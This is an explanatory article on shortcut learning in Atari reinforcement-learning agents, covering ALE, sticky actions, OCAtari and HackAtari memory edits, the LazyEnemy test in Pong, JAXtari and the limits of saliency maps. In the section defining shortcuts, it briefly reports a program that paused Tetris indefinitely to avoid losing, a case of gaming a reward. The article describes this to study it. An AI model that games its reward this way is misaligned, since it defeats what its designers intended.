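# Shortcut strategies exposed by memory-level modifications of Atari games

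## Atari agents, their scores and what counts as a shortcut

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Video games suit it because they keep score, and researchers have used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, for more than a decade. Agents now play many of these games better than people do, but a high score does not show how the agent earned it. An agent may depend on a feature of the screen that happens to go along with success in the standard game, and it will then fail once that feature changes. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and elsewhere look for these shortcuts by editing the emulated console's memory while a trained agent plays. Their best-known finding is that agents playing Pong steer by the opponent's paddle.

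### The learning loop

The standard software for this work is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* and built on an open-source emulator of the Atari console. The console is very simple by modern standards, with a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, a joystick and single button that together allow 18 actions, and 128 bytes of working memory (RAM).

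At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, normally the screen image, and chooses an action. The emulator then advances the game and returns a new image and a reward, usually the change in the game's score since the last step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game, and the agent's score is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase this sum. Most algorithms maximise a discounted sum, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that earlier points count slightly more than later ones.

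*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern for most later work. Its neural network received only the images, the rewards, a signal for the end of the game and the list of possible actions, and had no access to the emulator's memory.

They also settled the form of the input. They turned each frame grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames into one observation. Stacking matters because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Each observation contains 28,224 brightness values, with no labels such as "ball" or "opponent". Agents that receive this kind of input are called pixel agents, while object-centric agents receive input already organised by objects. Most set-ups also skip frames, so the agent chooses an action once every four frames and the emulator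 repeats it in between. At 60 frames a second, the agent makes 15 decisions per second of play.

Four learning algorithms recur in the research on shortcuts:

- DQN (Deep Q-Network), the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, estimates for each available action the discounted sum of rewards that will follow it, $Q(s,a)$, and picks the action with the highest estimate. It learns by moving each estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.
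- C51 estimates a whole probability distribution over that future sum where DQN estimates only its average; as *Plasticine* (2025) sets out, it spreads the probability over a fixed grid of possible values.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) changes the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits how far any single update can move it.
- IMPALA also trains a policy directly, but collects experience from many copies of the game in parallel and corrects for the fact that slightly outdated versions of the policy produced some of it.

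These differences greatly affect the score. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced C51, which needed only 50 million frames to beat a fully trained DQN on 45 of 57 games. By 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a more elaborate system had succeeded on 57 games. But all four algorithms learn from the game's reward, which carries no information about which part of the screen a good action should depend on.

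### Training and testing on the same game

In most of machine learning, testing a model on its own training data is bad practice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore proposed dividing the Atari games, so that researchers would tune a method on five games and test it on fifty others. On each of those fifty, the agent still trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 evaluation episodes of the same game. This split guards against methods that suit only a handful of games, but not against agents that fit themselves to the peculiarities of one game.

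Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended dropping the separate evaluation phase and reporting the average score over the last 100 episodes of training. They sensibly wanted agents that perform well while they learn, but their protocol has no test separate from training. Agents customarily train for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, on one version of one game.

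Machado and colleagues worried that Atari games are almost entirely deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. To show how well this can work, they described an algorithm called the Brute, which essentially replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a change. In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN.

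Their remedy was sticky actions. At each time step the emulator executes the agent's new action $a$ only with some probability, and otherwise repeats the action it executed just before:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

The usual value of $\varsigma$ is 0.25, which is also the default in the current version of the software, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page. The disturbance is mild. If the agent keeps choosing the same action, a delay of at least three frames (a twentieth of a second) occurs about once in 64 times. This still reduced the Brute's average Asterix score to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

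Sticky actions change only the timing of the agent's own moves. The opponent in Pong follows the same program, objects have the same colours, and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man has the same walls. Researchers also commonly start each episode with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, which doesn't change the game's rules or appearance either. An agent can be robust to both kinds of variation even if it has only played against one kind of opponent.

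Many Atari games had switches for game mode and difficulty, which Machado and colleagues made available in ALE. Pong, for example, has two modes and four difficulty settings. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) therefore overstate when they write in *HackAtari* that Atari games provide no variations. But the original programmers chose these settings to entertain players, so researchers can rarely use them to change one cue while holding the rest of the game fixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing agents in identical environments has hidden their reliance on shortcuts.

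### What a shortcut is

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image recognition and language as much as from games. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Relying on a shortcut differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on those new examples too, and fails only when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

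Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate a shortcut with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learned to sort them and did equally well on new pictures with the same layout. When they broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to sort by position. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). No number of extra pictures with the same layout could have distinguished between these rules.

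People decide which of these rules is the intended one, as the paper acknowledges. Nothing in the pictures makes shape the right answer. Calling something a shortcut therefore requires two claims, one about what the model relies on and another about what its designers wanted it to rely on. In a ball game, the second claim is usually easy to accept.

The Brute fits the definition of a shortcut well. Its memorised sequences worked because the emulator was deterministic, an incidental regularity, and failed when sticky actions removed that determinism. The later experiments with edited games test reliance on other regularities in the same way.

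Geirhos and colleagues also use "shortcut" more broadly, for loopholes in a reward. One of their examples is a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The reward was at fault there because it made pausing a good move. In the narrower sense that matters for Pong, the reward may be sound, but the agent may still earn it by attending to the wrong thing.

### Why reward cannot separate cues that always agree

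A made-up game shows the difficulty. A ball drops on the left or the right of the screen, and the agent must move a basket to that side. The agent gets +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Two lamps are above the playing field, and during training the lamp on the ball's side always lights up. One agent follows the ball and another follows the lamp.

| Ball | Lamp | Occurs in training? | Reward for following the ball | Reward for following the lamp |
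|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | +1 | +1 |
| right | right | yes | +1 | +1 |
| left | right | no | +1 | −1 |
| right | left | no | +1 | −1 |

In the two situations that occur in training, both agents make the same move and collect the same reward. The same is true of longer games. If two policies choose the same action in every situation that training produces, then from the same start they have the same odds of reaching each next situation until the episode ends, so their expected total rewards are equal. More training of the same kind will not distinguish them, and neither will a better algorithm that learns from reward alone. A person watching the two agents play in these situations could not tell them apart either.

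Something other than reward must then determine which rule the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues point to the network's design, the training data, the quantity it optimises and the optimisation procedure, which together make some patterns easier to learn than others. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken the shortcut in the stars and moons example, because its structure makes position harder to use.

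Real cues rarely agree perfectly. Suppose the lamp is right 95% of the time. Following the ball then earns 1.0 per drop, while following the lamp earns 0.9 ($0.95 - 0.05$). An agent that learned to follow the lamp early would gain only 0.1 per drop by switching to the ball. A network may also use a mixture of the two cues.

The table suggests testing for this by creating the situations in its bottom two rows. If the lamp lights on the wrong side and the agent goes there, it was following the lamp. Switching both lamps off is a weaker test. It removes the lamp-follower's cue, but an agent that follows the ball has also never seen the screen with both lamps off, and it might play badly just because the picture is unfamiliar. A drop in score after a change to the screen is evidence of a shortcut, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else the change disturbed.

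Geirhos and colleagues also say that a good test should have a well-defined intended solution and be difficult for most current models. The lamp test has such a solution, since the ball still falls in plain view. Choosing tests that most models struggle with is reasonable for finding faults, but it makes the share of tests that agents fail a poor guide to how common shortcuts are.

### Reading the scores

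In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. The first side to reach 21 points wins. The reported score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21 and is negative when the agent loses. In experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents trained on standard Pong averaged 16.0 on that game, equivalent to winning 21 to 5. The same agents averaged −12.6 on a variation with a changed opponent, equivalent to losing about 8 to 21. Random play on that variation scored −20.1, or roughly 1 to 21.

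Other games count in hundreds or thousands, so comparisons across games need a common scale. Blüml and colleagues use the human-normalized score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{A - R}{|H - R|}$$

Here $A$ is the agent's average score, $R$ the score of random play and $H$ that of a reference human. The normalized score is 0 for random play and 1 for the reference human, so it depends heavily on which human is chosen. Blüml and colleagues take their reference scores from professional game testers, whereas the players in the smaller user study of Delfosse and colleagues averaged −13.7 at standard Pong. If random play scores about −20, an agent that averages 16 has a human-normalized score of 5.7 relative to those players, but 1.03 relative to an expert who wins by 15 points.

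## Reading and rewriting game memory with OCAtari and HackAtari

To run something like the lamp test on a real Atari game, a researcher has to change one cue and leave the rest of the game alone. Blüml and colleagues point out that the games' source code is proprietary and not publicly available, so the researcher can't make the change there. ALE runs the machine code from the original cartridges, which has no labels to show which instructions move the opponent in Pong.

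The emulator gives access to the console's RAM, where a running game keeps its current state. The hard part is finding the byte that holds a particular value, such as the opponent's position. A researcher who has found it can read it or overwrite it while an agent plays.

### From bytes to objects

Each byte of RAM, or cell, holds a number from 0 to 255 with no indication of what it stands for. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) reports that some cells hold timers or counters that matter little for play, and that some games pack an object's type, its orientation and its distance from a reference point into a single byte. Researchers trained agents on the raw bytes as early as 2016, but it is hard to tell what such an agent bases its decisions on.

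In 2019, Anand and colleagues released AtariARI, a tool that labels some of the memory cells. They disassembled the games, turning machine code back into readable instructions, to find where each one stored quantities such as the player's position. AtariARI reports the values of those cells at every step.

A labelled memory cell can still be hard to interpret. In Kangaroo, the memory records the player's height as a category rather than a screen coordinate. In River Raid, software must compute some positions from a grid point and an offset. Delfosse and colleagues also report that AtariARI covered 22 games but, for six of them, lacked information that a player needs, such as the divers and the oxygen bar in Seaquest or the shields in Space Invaders.

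For each frame, OCAtari (Object-Centric Atari) returns a list of objects, each with a category, position, width, height and colour. In Pong, the list contains the two paddles, the ball and the two scores, and the user can filter out the scores. "Object" here means something small that the player can interact with, so walls and mazes count as background.

OCAtari can produce this list in two ways:

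- The screen extractor (the Vision Extraction Method) searches the image for known colours and applies rules about where each object can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, but it always stays between the white lines, so its location identifies it. This extractor finds only what is visible in the frame.
- The memory extractor (the RAM Extraction Method) reads the relevant cells and converts them into the same kind of list. It keeps track of an object even when the object blinks or passes behind another one.

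To find the relevant cells, the team used the screen extractor to record objects while people, random agents and trained DQN agents played. They then looked for correlations between each object property and each of the 128 cells. They also changed individual cells to see what happened on the screen. At publication, the screen extractor supported 46 games and the memory extractor 44.

### How well the two extractors agree

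Delfosse and colleagues tested the memory extractor by comparing its lists with those of the screen extractor, over 500 frames for each combination of game and agent. They counted an object as a match if the two extractors placed its centre within 5 pixels. Precision is the share of objects from the memory extractor that the screen extractor also found, and recall is the share of objects from the screen extractor that the memory extractor also found. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. These are some of the results, in per cent, on frames from games played by DQN agents:

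| Game | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.5 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Pong | 94.3 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Kangaroo | 98.3 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Freeway | 98.6 | 87.3 | 92.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 72.1 | 99.3 | 83.6 |
| Gopher | 98.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Mean of all games tested | 88.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 |

These figures measure agreement between the two extractors, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Precision is low in Ms. Pac-Man partly because ghosts blink and overlap, and the memory extractor correctly keeps listing ghosts that the screen extractor cannot detect. Many games also stop drawing some objects for a few frames after the player dies, while the memory stays unchanged. But the team used the screen extractor to find the memory cells, so its mistakes could carry over to the memory extractor without lowering agreement. For Pong, Kangaroo and Freeway, which matter most for the research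 on shortcuts, agreement is high enough that large errors are unlikely.

A tolerance of 5 pixels is generous for an object as small as the ball in Pong. A stricter measure is the area where the two extractors' boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For Pong this is 83%, and Delfosse and colleagues attribute the shortfall to slight instabilities in how the game draws the ball.

The memory extractor is also 50 times faster on average, because it needs only a few simple operations and no image processing. That makes it practical for training object-centric agents, which need a new list of objects at each of millions of steps. SPACE and SPOC, two neural network methods that learn to find objects by themselves, did worse on these small shapes, with average F1 scores of 31.5% and 77.3% across seven games, compared with 93.9% for the memory extractor.

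Because hidden objects can be tracked through memory, the same variation can test different things depending on where an agent gets its input. In the NoEnemy variation of Pong, the opponent plays but does not appear on the screen, so a pixel agent cannot see it. An object-centric agent that gets its object list from memory could still receive the opponent's exact position, unless the experimenter also removes the opponent from the list.

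### Three kinds of change

OCAtari has commands for reading memory and writing to it. Delfosse and colleagues used the same knowledge of the memory cells to build HackAtari, a collection of ready-made game variations. Its functions change the games in three ways.

Some modifications overwrite chosen memory cells at every step, which is necessary whenever the game itself keeps updating a value. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine's oxygen runs down continuously, so a variation with unlimited oxygen has to keep refilling it. Removing an object from a game usually works the same way.

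Changes at reset happen once, at the start of an episode, and the game then runs normally. They can start Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze or put the kangaroo on a random floor.

Changes to the reward replace the number that the agent receives for its actions, without altering the game. This can be useful in Skiing, where the agent gets a combined score only at the end of a run, which makes it very hard to learn which turns were good. HackAtari's example function reads cell 107, which counts down from 32 as the skier passes the gates, and gives the agent 100 points whenever the value changes. As printed, it would also give 100 points at the start of most new runs, when the counter jumps back to 32.

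Delfosse and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 write a reward function for Seaquest. The original game mainly rewards shooting, and they wanted to encourage a more peaceful style of play in which the agent rescues divers. The function gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up a diver but still gives 0.05 for destroying an enemy, so it only partly captures what they intended.

These reward changes matter for training. A trained pixel agent chooses its actions from the screen alone, so changing the reward during a test does not affect how it plays. Only changes to the game itself can show which cues it relies on.

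The simplest example of a modified game is Freeway, in which the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars drive in formation at the same speed. The paper does not explain why this range has eleven cells for ten cars. A user can apply both changes together.

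Turning the cars black doesn't change their positions or speeds, so an agent that steers by position should cross just as well. Making the cars drive in formation changes when gaps appear, so even an agent that watches the traffic properly may need to adjust its timing.

HackAtari can also change colours in any game by replacing pixel values in the finished image, which doesn't require knowing the memory cells. Delfosse and colleagues recommend this only for testing agents or building datasets, because processing every frame takes a lot of computation. According to Blüml and colleagues, memory edits add almost no time, so agents can train on the edited games as quickly as on the originals.

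The collection has grown quickly. Delfosse and colleagues described 50 variations of 16 games in 2024, although their appendix lists modifications for 19. A year later, Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. These totals depend on what counts as a variation. In Pong, for example, the user can make the ball drift in any of four directions at any of five strengths, which could count as one variation, four or twenty.

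### Building LazyEnemy

Some values appear in memory twice. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both contain the position of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 does not, because the program does not use that value and replaces it at the next step. Both cells correlate perfectly with the paddle's position on screen, so researchers have to change each one and see what happens to tell them apart. Experimenters use the same method to find out which cue an agent uses.

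The best-known variation of Pong builds on cell 21. In the standard game, as Blüml and colleagues describe it, the opponent moves down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above it. Its height is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball. LazyEnemy breaks this link by making the opponent stand still from its own return until the agent hits the ball. Delfosse and colleagues did this by comparing the ball's position at successive steps. In pseudocode, the method looks like this:

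```
previous_x = ball's horizontal position
held_y     = RAM[21]

at every step:
    x = ball's horizontal position
    if x > previous_x:       # ball moving right, towards the agent
        RAM[21] = held_y     # put the opponent back where it was
    else:                    # ball moving left, towards the opponent
        held_y = RAM[21]     # let it move and note its position
    previous_x = x
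```

Suppose the opponent returns the ball while cell 21 contains 100. At the next step, the game's program moves the opponent to 102 to follow the ball, and the edit moves it back to 100. This repeats until the agent hits the ball. The edit then stops, and the opponent moves as usual. HackAtari leaves the program that controls the opponent unchanged and only undoes its moves while the ball travels toward the agent.

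Blüml and colleagues describe a slightly different method. They found the memory cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed, and whenever its value is positive, meaning the ball is moving toward the agent, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. Reading this one cell replaces the condition `x > previous_x`. This is a little more robust, because the ball jumps back to the middle after a point, and comparing positions across that jump can give the wrong direction for one step. The two versions should behave alike in normal play.

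LazyEnemy is a well-targeted edit. The ball stays visible and moves by the same rules, the agent's paddle works normally, and the screen contains nothing the agent hasn't seen before. The opponent's position becomes misleading only while the ball is on its way to the agent, which is when the agent has to decide where to move. If anything, the game should become easier, since the opponent has less time to get into position for its next shot. Yet the PPO agents in the earlier scoring example lost to this opponent.

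### What memory edits cannot change, and what else they disturb

RAM holds the current state of a game, while the rules and much of the scenery are part of the program on the cartridge, so a memory edit can change only the state. OCAtari cannot extract the mazes of Ms. Pac-Man because RAM does not contain the layout of their walls. HackAtari can switch the game to another of its built-in mazes, but it cannot draw a new one. The ladders in Kangaroo are always in the same places because RAM does not store their positions, so researchers cannot use memory edits to test whether an agent looks for the ladders or has just memorised a route.

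This limits the questions that researchers can ask. Many HackAtari variations remove part of a game, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo, the barrels in Donkey Kong or the police in Bank Heist. Blüml and colleagues see an advantage in this, because such removals usually make a game easier, and an agent that fails on an easier game has probably learned something other than the intended skill. But removals don't always help the player. People scored worse at Boxing when they could punch with only one arm, and removing the shields from Space Invaders leaves the player with no shelter from enemy fire.

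An edit can also change more than its author intended:

- A change of background colour in Chopper Command changes the colour of the enemies too. If an agent's score falls, the experimenter cannot tell which of the two colours was responsible.
- Without monkeys and coconuts in Kangaroo, or barrels in Donkey Kong, nothing is left that would normally kill the player. Delfosse and colleagues had to stop these games at 50,000 points. Every person who played Donkey Kong without barrels reached that limit, so their average shows only where the limit was.
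- Enemies are often a source of points. Once they are gone from Seaquest, the player can score only by rescuing six divers, and a PPO agent that trained on this variation failed to learn it. The game had become safer, but its rewards had become much rarer.

An agent may score badly on a game without enemies because it depended on a shortcut, or because most of its points came from the enemies. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so it helps to look at what the agent does. LazyEnemy largely avoids this problem because the agent still gains and loses points in the same way.

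### Rewriting the games in JAXtari

If the source code is not available, researchers can also write their own. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics processors (GPUs). It contains no emulator and no original machine code. Its developers programmed object movement, collisions, scoring and the end of the game from scratch. The game's state consists of named variables, so lists of objects come directly from the game, without an extractor.

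Users can modify a game in two ways. They can replace part of its code before it compiles, or they can adjust the state after each step, much as HackAtari does. For example, to remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, a user can replace the function that controls them with one that does nothing, or let the game run and delete the monkeys after every step. To use a standard modification, such as LazyEnemy for Pong, a user only has to name it when starting the game.

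Access to the rules makes new tests possible. JAXtari can move the ladders in Kangaroo to the centre of the screen, mirror them or add a fourth one to each level. It can also replace the ladders with ropes, turn coconuts into larger fireballs, or make the bell deadly. In Pong, it can make the opponent move at random, which removes the link between the opponent and the ball more thoroughly than LazyEnemy does. Kangaroo has 25 listed modifications, but 22 of the 45 games have none yet.

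More freedom also makes it easier to build a bad test. An agent that learned to collect bonuses cannot know that a bonus has become harmful, so its failure is little evidence of a shortcut. Changes to the reward are even worse in a zero-shot test. If punches lose points in a modified version of Kangaroo, a trained agent will play as before, and its score will fall only because the scoring is different. Delfosse and colleagues include changed rewards in their proposed testing protocol, but they also warn that not every modification is a meaningful test and recommend that researchers report the different types separately.

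#### Speed

JAXtari is fast because thousands of copies of a game run on the same GPU as the agent's neural network. The standard set-up runs the emulator on CPUs and must keep sending data between them and the GPU. JAXtari can also skip drawing unneeded frames, and it draws the rest directly at the reduced size that agents use.

On one GPU, the 15 games in the paper's benchmark ran at 1 million or more steps per second, while the fastest versions of ALE reached at most 360,000 on a machine with 128 processor cores. The average speed-up for pixel agents was about fivefold. Simple games such as Pong exceeded 100 million steps per second when the program output only lists of objects.

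These figures cover only the games, and training takes longer because the network also has to learn. PPO agents took an average of 32 minutes to train for 100 million steps from pixels, and 8 minutes from lists of objects. At four frames per step, 100 million steps is 400 million frames, twice the usual amount. The PPO agents in the 2024 HackAtari experiments trained at 400 to 600 steps per second on a shared server, so 100 million steps would have taken them two to three days.

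Jaxtari's documentation advertises training up to 16,000 times faster. The measured comparisons in the paper are a better guide, and the speedups they show are still impressive. An experimenter can now train agents on a game, test them on a dozen modifications and try a new idea, all on the same day.

#### Fidelity

A rebuilt game is useful for studying Atari agents only if it resembles the original. Delfosse and colleagues did not aim for an exact copy. They wanted agents to find the games about equally hard and to learn them in a similar way, and they checked this in four stages:

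1. A language model compiled a specification of each game from its official documentation and the original manuals.
2. Another language model compared the code with the specification, looking for missing rules and for code that matched no rule.
3. People reviewed the results and played the original and the new version side by side.
4. PPO agents trained on both versions, so that the team could compare their learning curves.

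In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes and normally loses a block when reversing a floe's direction. The code check found that the player loses no block once the igloo is complete, an exception missing from the specification. A person then confirmed that the original game does the same.

The learning curves are less precise evidence. Across the 15 games, pixel agents followed comparable trajectories on both versions and ended with scores of the same order of magnitude, though one score could still be several times the other. The paper mentions measurements of how far each game diverges from the original but does not report the figures. The team also did not train agents on the original games and then test them in JAXtari. They argue that such agents are too sensitive to small differences for this to work, which is plausible, but without such a test it remains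 uncertain how closely the two versions match.

JAXtari has some known differences from the original games. It generates random numbers differently, calculates positions with a different kind of arithmetic, and lacks the mode and difficulty switches. The reported experiments also ran without sticky actions, which ALE uses by default. Users without a licence for the original graphics can play with plain coloured rectangles, which look quite different to a pixel agent.

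For research on shortcuts, a new version of a game must match the original in more than rules and scores. The shortcut in Pong depends on how closely the opponent follows the ball, a detail that no manual describes and that hardly affects how a person experiences the game. A new version could get every rule right and still make the opponent's position a slightly better or worse indicator of the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents exploit the same shortcuts in both versions of some games, including Kangaroo and Bank Heist. That is encouraging, but researchers who find a new shortcut in JAXtari should still check it in ALE, at least where a memory edit can reproduce the test.

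## How the Pong shortcut was found

The shortcut in Pong was first found in a decision tree, then checked with altered versions of the game. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) tested a new kind of agent called a SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent), which makes decisions based on named objects and the relations between them. They read the rules of a SCoBot that played Pong well and found that it was moving its paddle according to the wrong object.

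### Reading the tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one quantity with a threshold. In Skiing, for example, a SCoBot steered right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels. A person can follow every step and judge whether it makes sense, which is not possible with the thousands of weights in even a small neural network.

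Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network with PPO for 20 million frames, then used an algorithm called VIPER to copy its behaviour into the tree. VIPER collects situations from the game, records the action the network would choose in each, and fits a tree that makes the same choices as often as possible. On standard Pong, SCoBots trained without human guidance averaged 17.2 points, against 16.4 for the pixel agents in the same experiments.

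Instead of the screen image, the network received OCAtari's list of objects and relations computed from that list, such as the distance between two objects along each axis. The vertical distances from the agent's paddle to the ball and to the opponent's paddle were therefore each available as a single number.

The published example shows the path through the tree for one moment of play. The agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles, and Delfosse and colleagues concluded that it was largely ignoring the ball. Other branches of the tree may well test the ball's position, however. The opponent easily catches flat shots, and Delfosse and colleagues estimate that a winning shot has to come off the outer 3 pixels at either end of the paddle. An agent that averages 17.2 points must hit such shots often, perhaps by keeping a fixed offset from the opponent's paddle or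 by using the ball for fine adjustments.

### Why the opponent's paddle is a good guide

The tree made sense once the researchers noticed that the opponent follows the ball's height with only a small delay. To measure how closely, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every 10 frames, which gives about 10,000 pairs. They calculated three correlation coefficients:

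| Coefficient | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | how well a straight line fits the pairs | 99.6% |
| Spearman | how well the rank orders of the two heights agree | 99.5% |
| Kendall | the share of comparisons in the same order, minus the share in the opposite order | 96.4% |

The paper's main text includes only the two results above 99%. The 96.4% figure is Kendall's coefficient, which is usually lower than Spearman's on the same data, so it doesn't indicate a weaker link. It means that in about 98% of randomly chosen pairs of moments, the opponent is higher at the moment when the ball is higher.

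The Pearson coefficient of 0.996 gives a rough idea of the error in pixels. According to the paper, paddle positions span 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a range of that size, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and an estimate of the ball's height from the opponent's position will typically be off by $45\sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 4$ pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that only lines up with the opponent should hit most balls.

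The rules "move towards the ball's height" and "move towards the opponent's height" therefore nearly always give the same move. They differ only when the agent's paddle is between the two heights, which are usually a few pixels apart. As with the lamp and the ball in the earlier made-up game, the reward does little to favor one rule over the other.

One weakness of this measurement is that it used a random agent. Random play loses almost every point, so the data contain few long rallies or difficult shots. A skilled agent wins by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it in time, and the correlation must be weaker during those shots. However, the agent needs the cue when the ball is coming towards it. At that point the opponent has usually just hit the ball and was level with it a moment earlier, so the cue is probably still good. The published figures do not separate balls moving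 towards the agent from balls moving away.

### The flicker explanation

The correlation explains why the shortcut works, but not why the agent relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle is the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

This explanation does not fit the agent in the paper, which got object positions from the console's memory. Flicker on the screen should not have affected it unless the values in memory are also unsteady, which the paper does not show. When two quantities are this similar, small random differences in training may determine which one an agent learns to depend on.

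Flicker is a better explanation for agents that learn from pixels. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained such agents in a Pong game they wrote, and the ball kept disappearing from the agents' input. Their network received the difference between successive frames, so a slow ball that occupied the same pixels in both frames cancelled out. Halving the image resolution also made the ball blink on some paths.

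After fixing both faults, they enlarged the ball further, from 2 to 6 pixels across (a figure caption gives 8), because they thought a more visible ball might serve the same purpose for the agent as a paddle that tracks it. The resulting agent outscored all their others and played well enough to compete against a person. They report no scores for the games against people, and they ran the experiment in a home-made game, so it only modestly supports the idea that agents rely on the paddle because the ball is hard to see.

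### How importance maps are made

Pixel agents have no readable list of rules, so researchers often inspect them with importance maps, also called saliency maps. A common method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It works as follows:

1. Give the agent's network a frame and record its outputs, one number for each action, before the network converts them into probabilities.
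2. Blur a small patch of the frame, which makes the network less certain about what is there, and record the outputs again.
3. Score the patch by how much the outputs changed.
4. Repeat this across the frame and colour each place by its score.

In symbols, if $\pi_u(I)$ is the list of outputs for the original input and $\pi_u(I')$ the list after blurring around the point $(i,j)$, the score is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

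Greydanus and colleagues used 80-by-80-pixel images and blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies per frame. Other methods instead use the network's gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output.

### Why the maps misled

The maps of Delfosse and colleagues highlighted both paddles and the ball for pixel agents trained on Pong with PPO and DQN. According to *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019), a Pong agent has to track the ball and use the opponent's location to decide where on its own paddle to hit the ball. An observer who sees all three objects highlighted will naturally assume that the agent is doing this.

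Other strategies produce the same map, however:

| Strategy | Own paddle | Ball | Opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ball | bright | bright | dark |
| Follow the ball and aim away from the opponent | bright | bright | bright |
| Follow the opponent | bright | dark | bright |
| Follow the opponent and correct slightly by the ball | bright | bright | bright |

An agent that follows the ball and aims away from the opponent has a sound strategy, but one that follows the opponent and uses the ball only for small corrections will fail when the opponent stops tracking the ball. Both agents need the ball and the two paddles, so all three objects are highlighted in both cases.

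The formula squares the change in each output and adds up the results for all actions, so the score is equally high whether blurring the opponent makes the agent more inclined to move up or down. The map therefore shows that a region affects the decision, but not how the agent uses it.

Delfosse and colleagues write that their results cast doubt on the faithfulness and granularity of such maps. The criticism of granularity is better supported, because the opponent's paddle did matter to these agents and the maps correctly highlighted it. The maps also highlighted the ball, which suggests the pixel agents did not ignore it completely.

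Saliency maps work better when the shortcut relies on something a good player would have no reason to look at. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would make. Maps of agents trained with these hints helped even non-experts spot that something was wrong. In Pong, the misleading cue is an object that good players also watch, so maps are less helpful.

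*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) had already warned against reading too much into these maps. It found that 46 claims about agents in 11 papers relied on such maps. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues also ran their own tests on Amidar, a maze game. The maps of a trained agent often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. They altered the score by freezing it, making it count down, resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, yet the maps stayed much the same. The agent was clearly sensitive to the score, but the maps did not show which changes would hurt its performance most.

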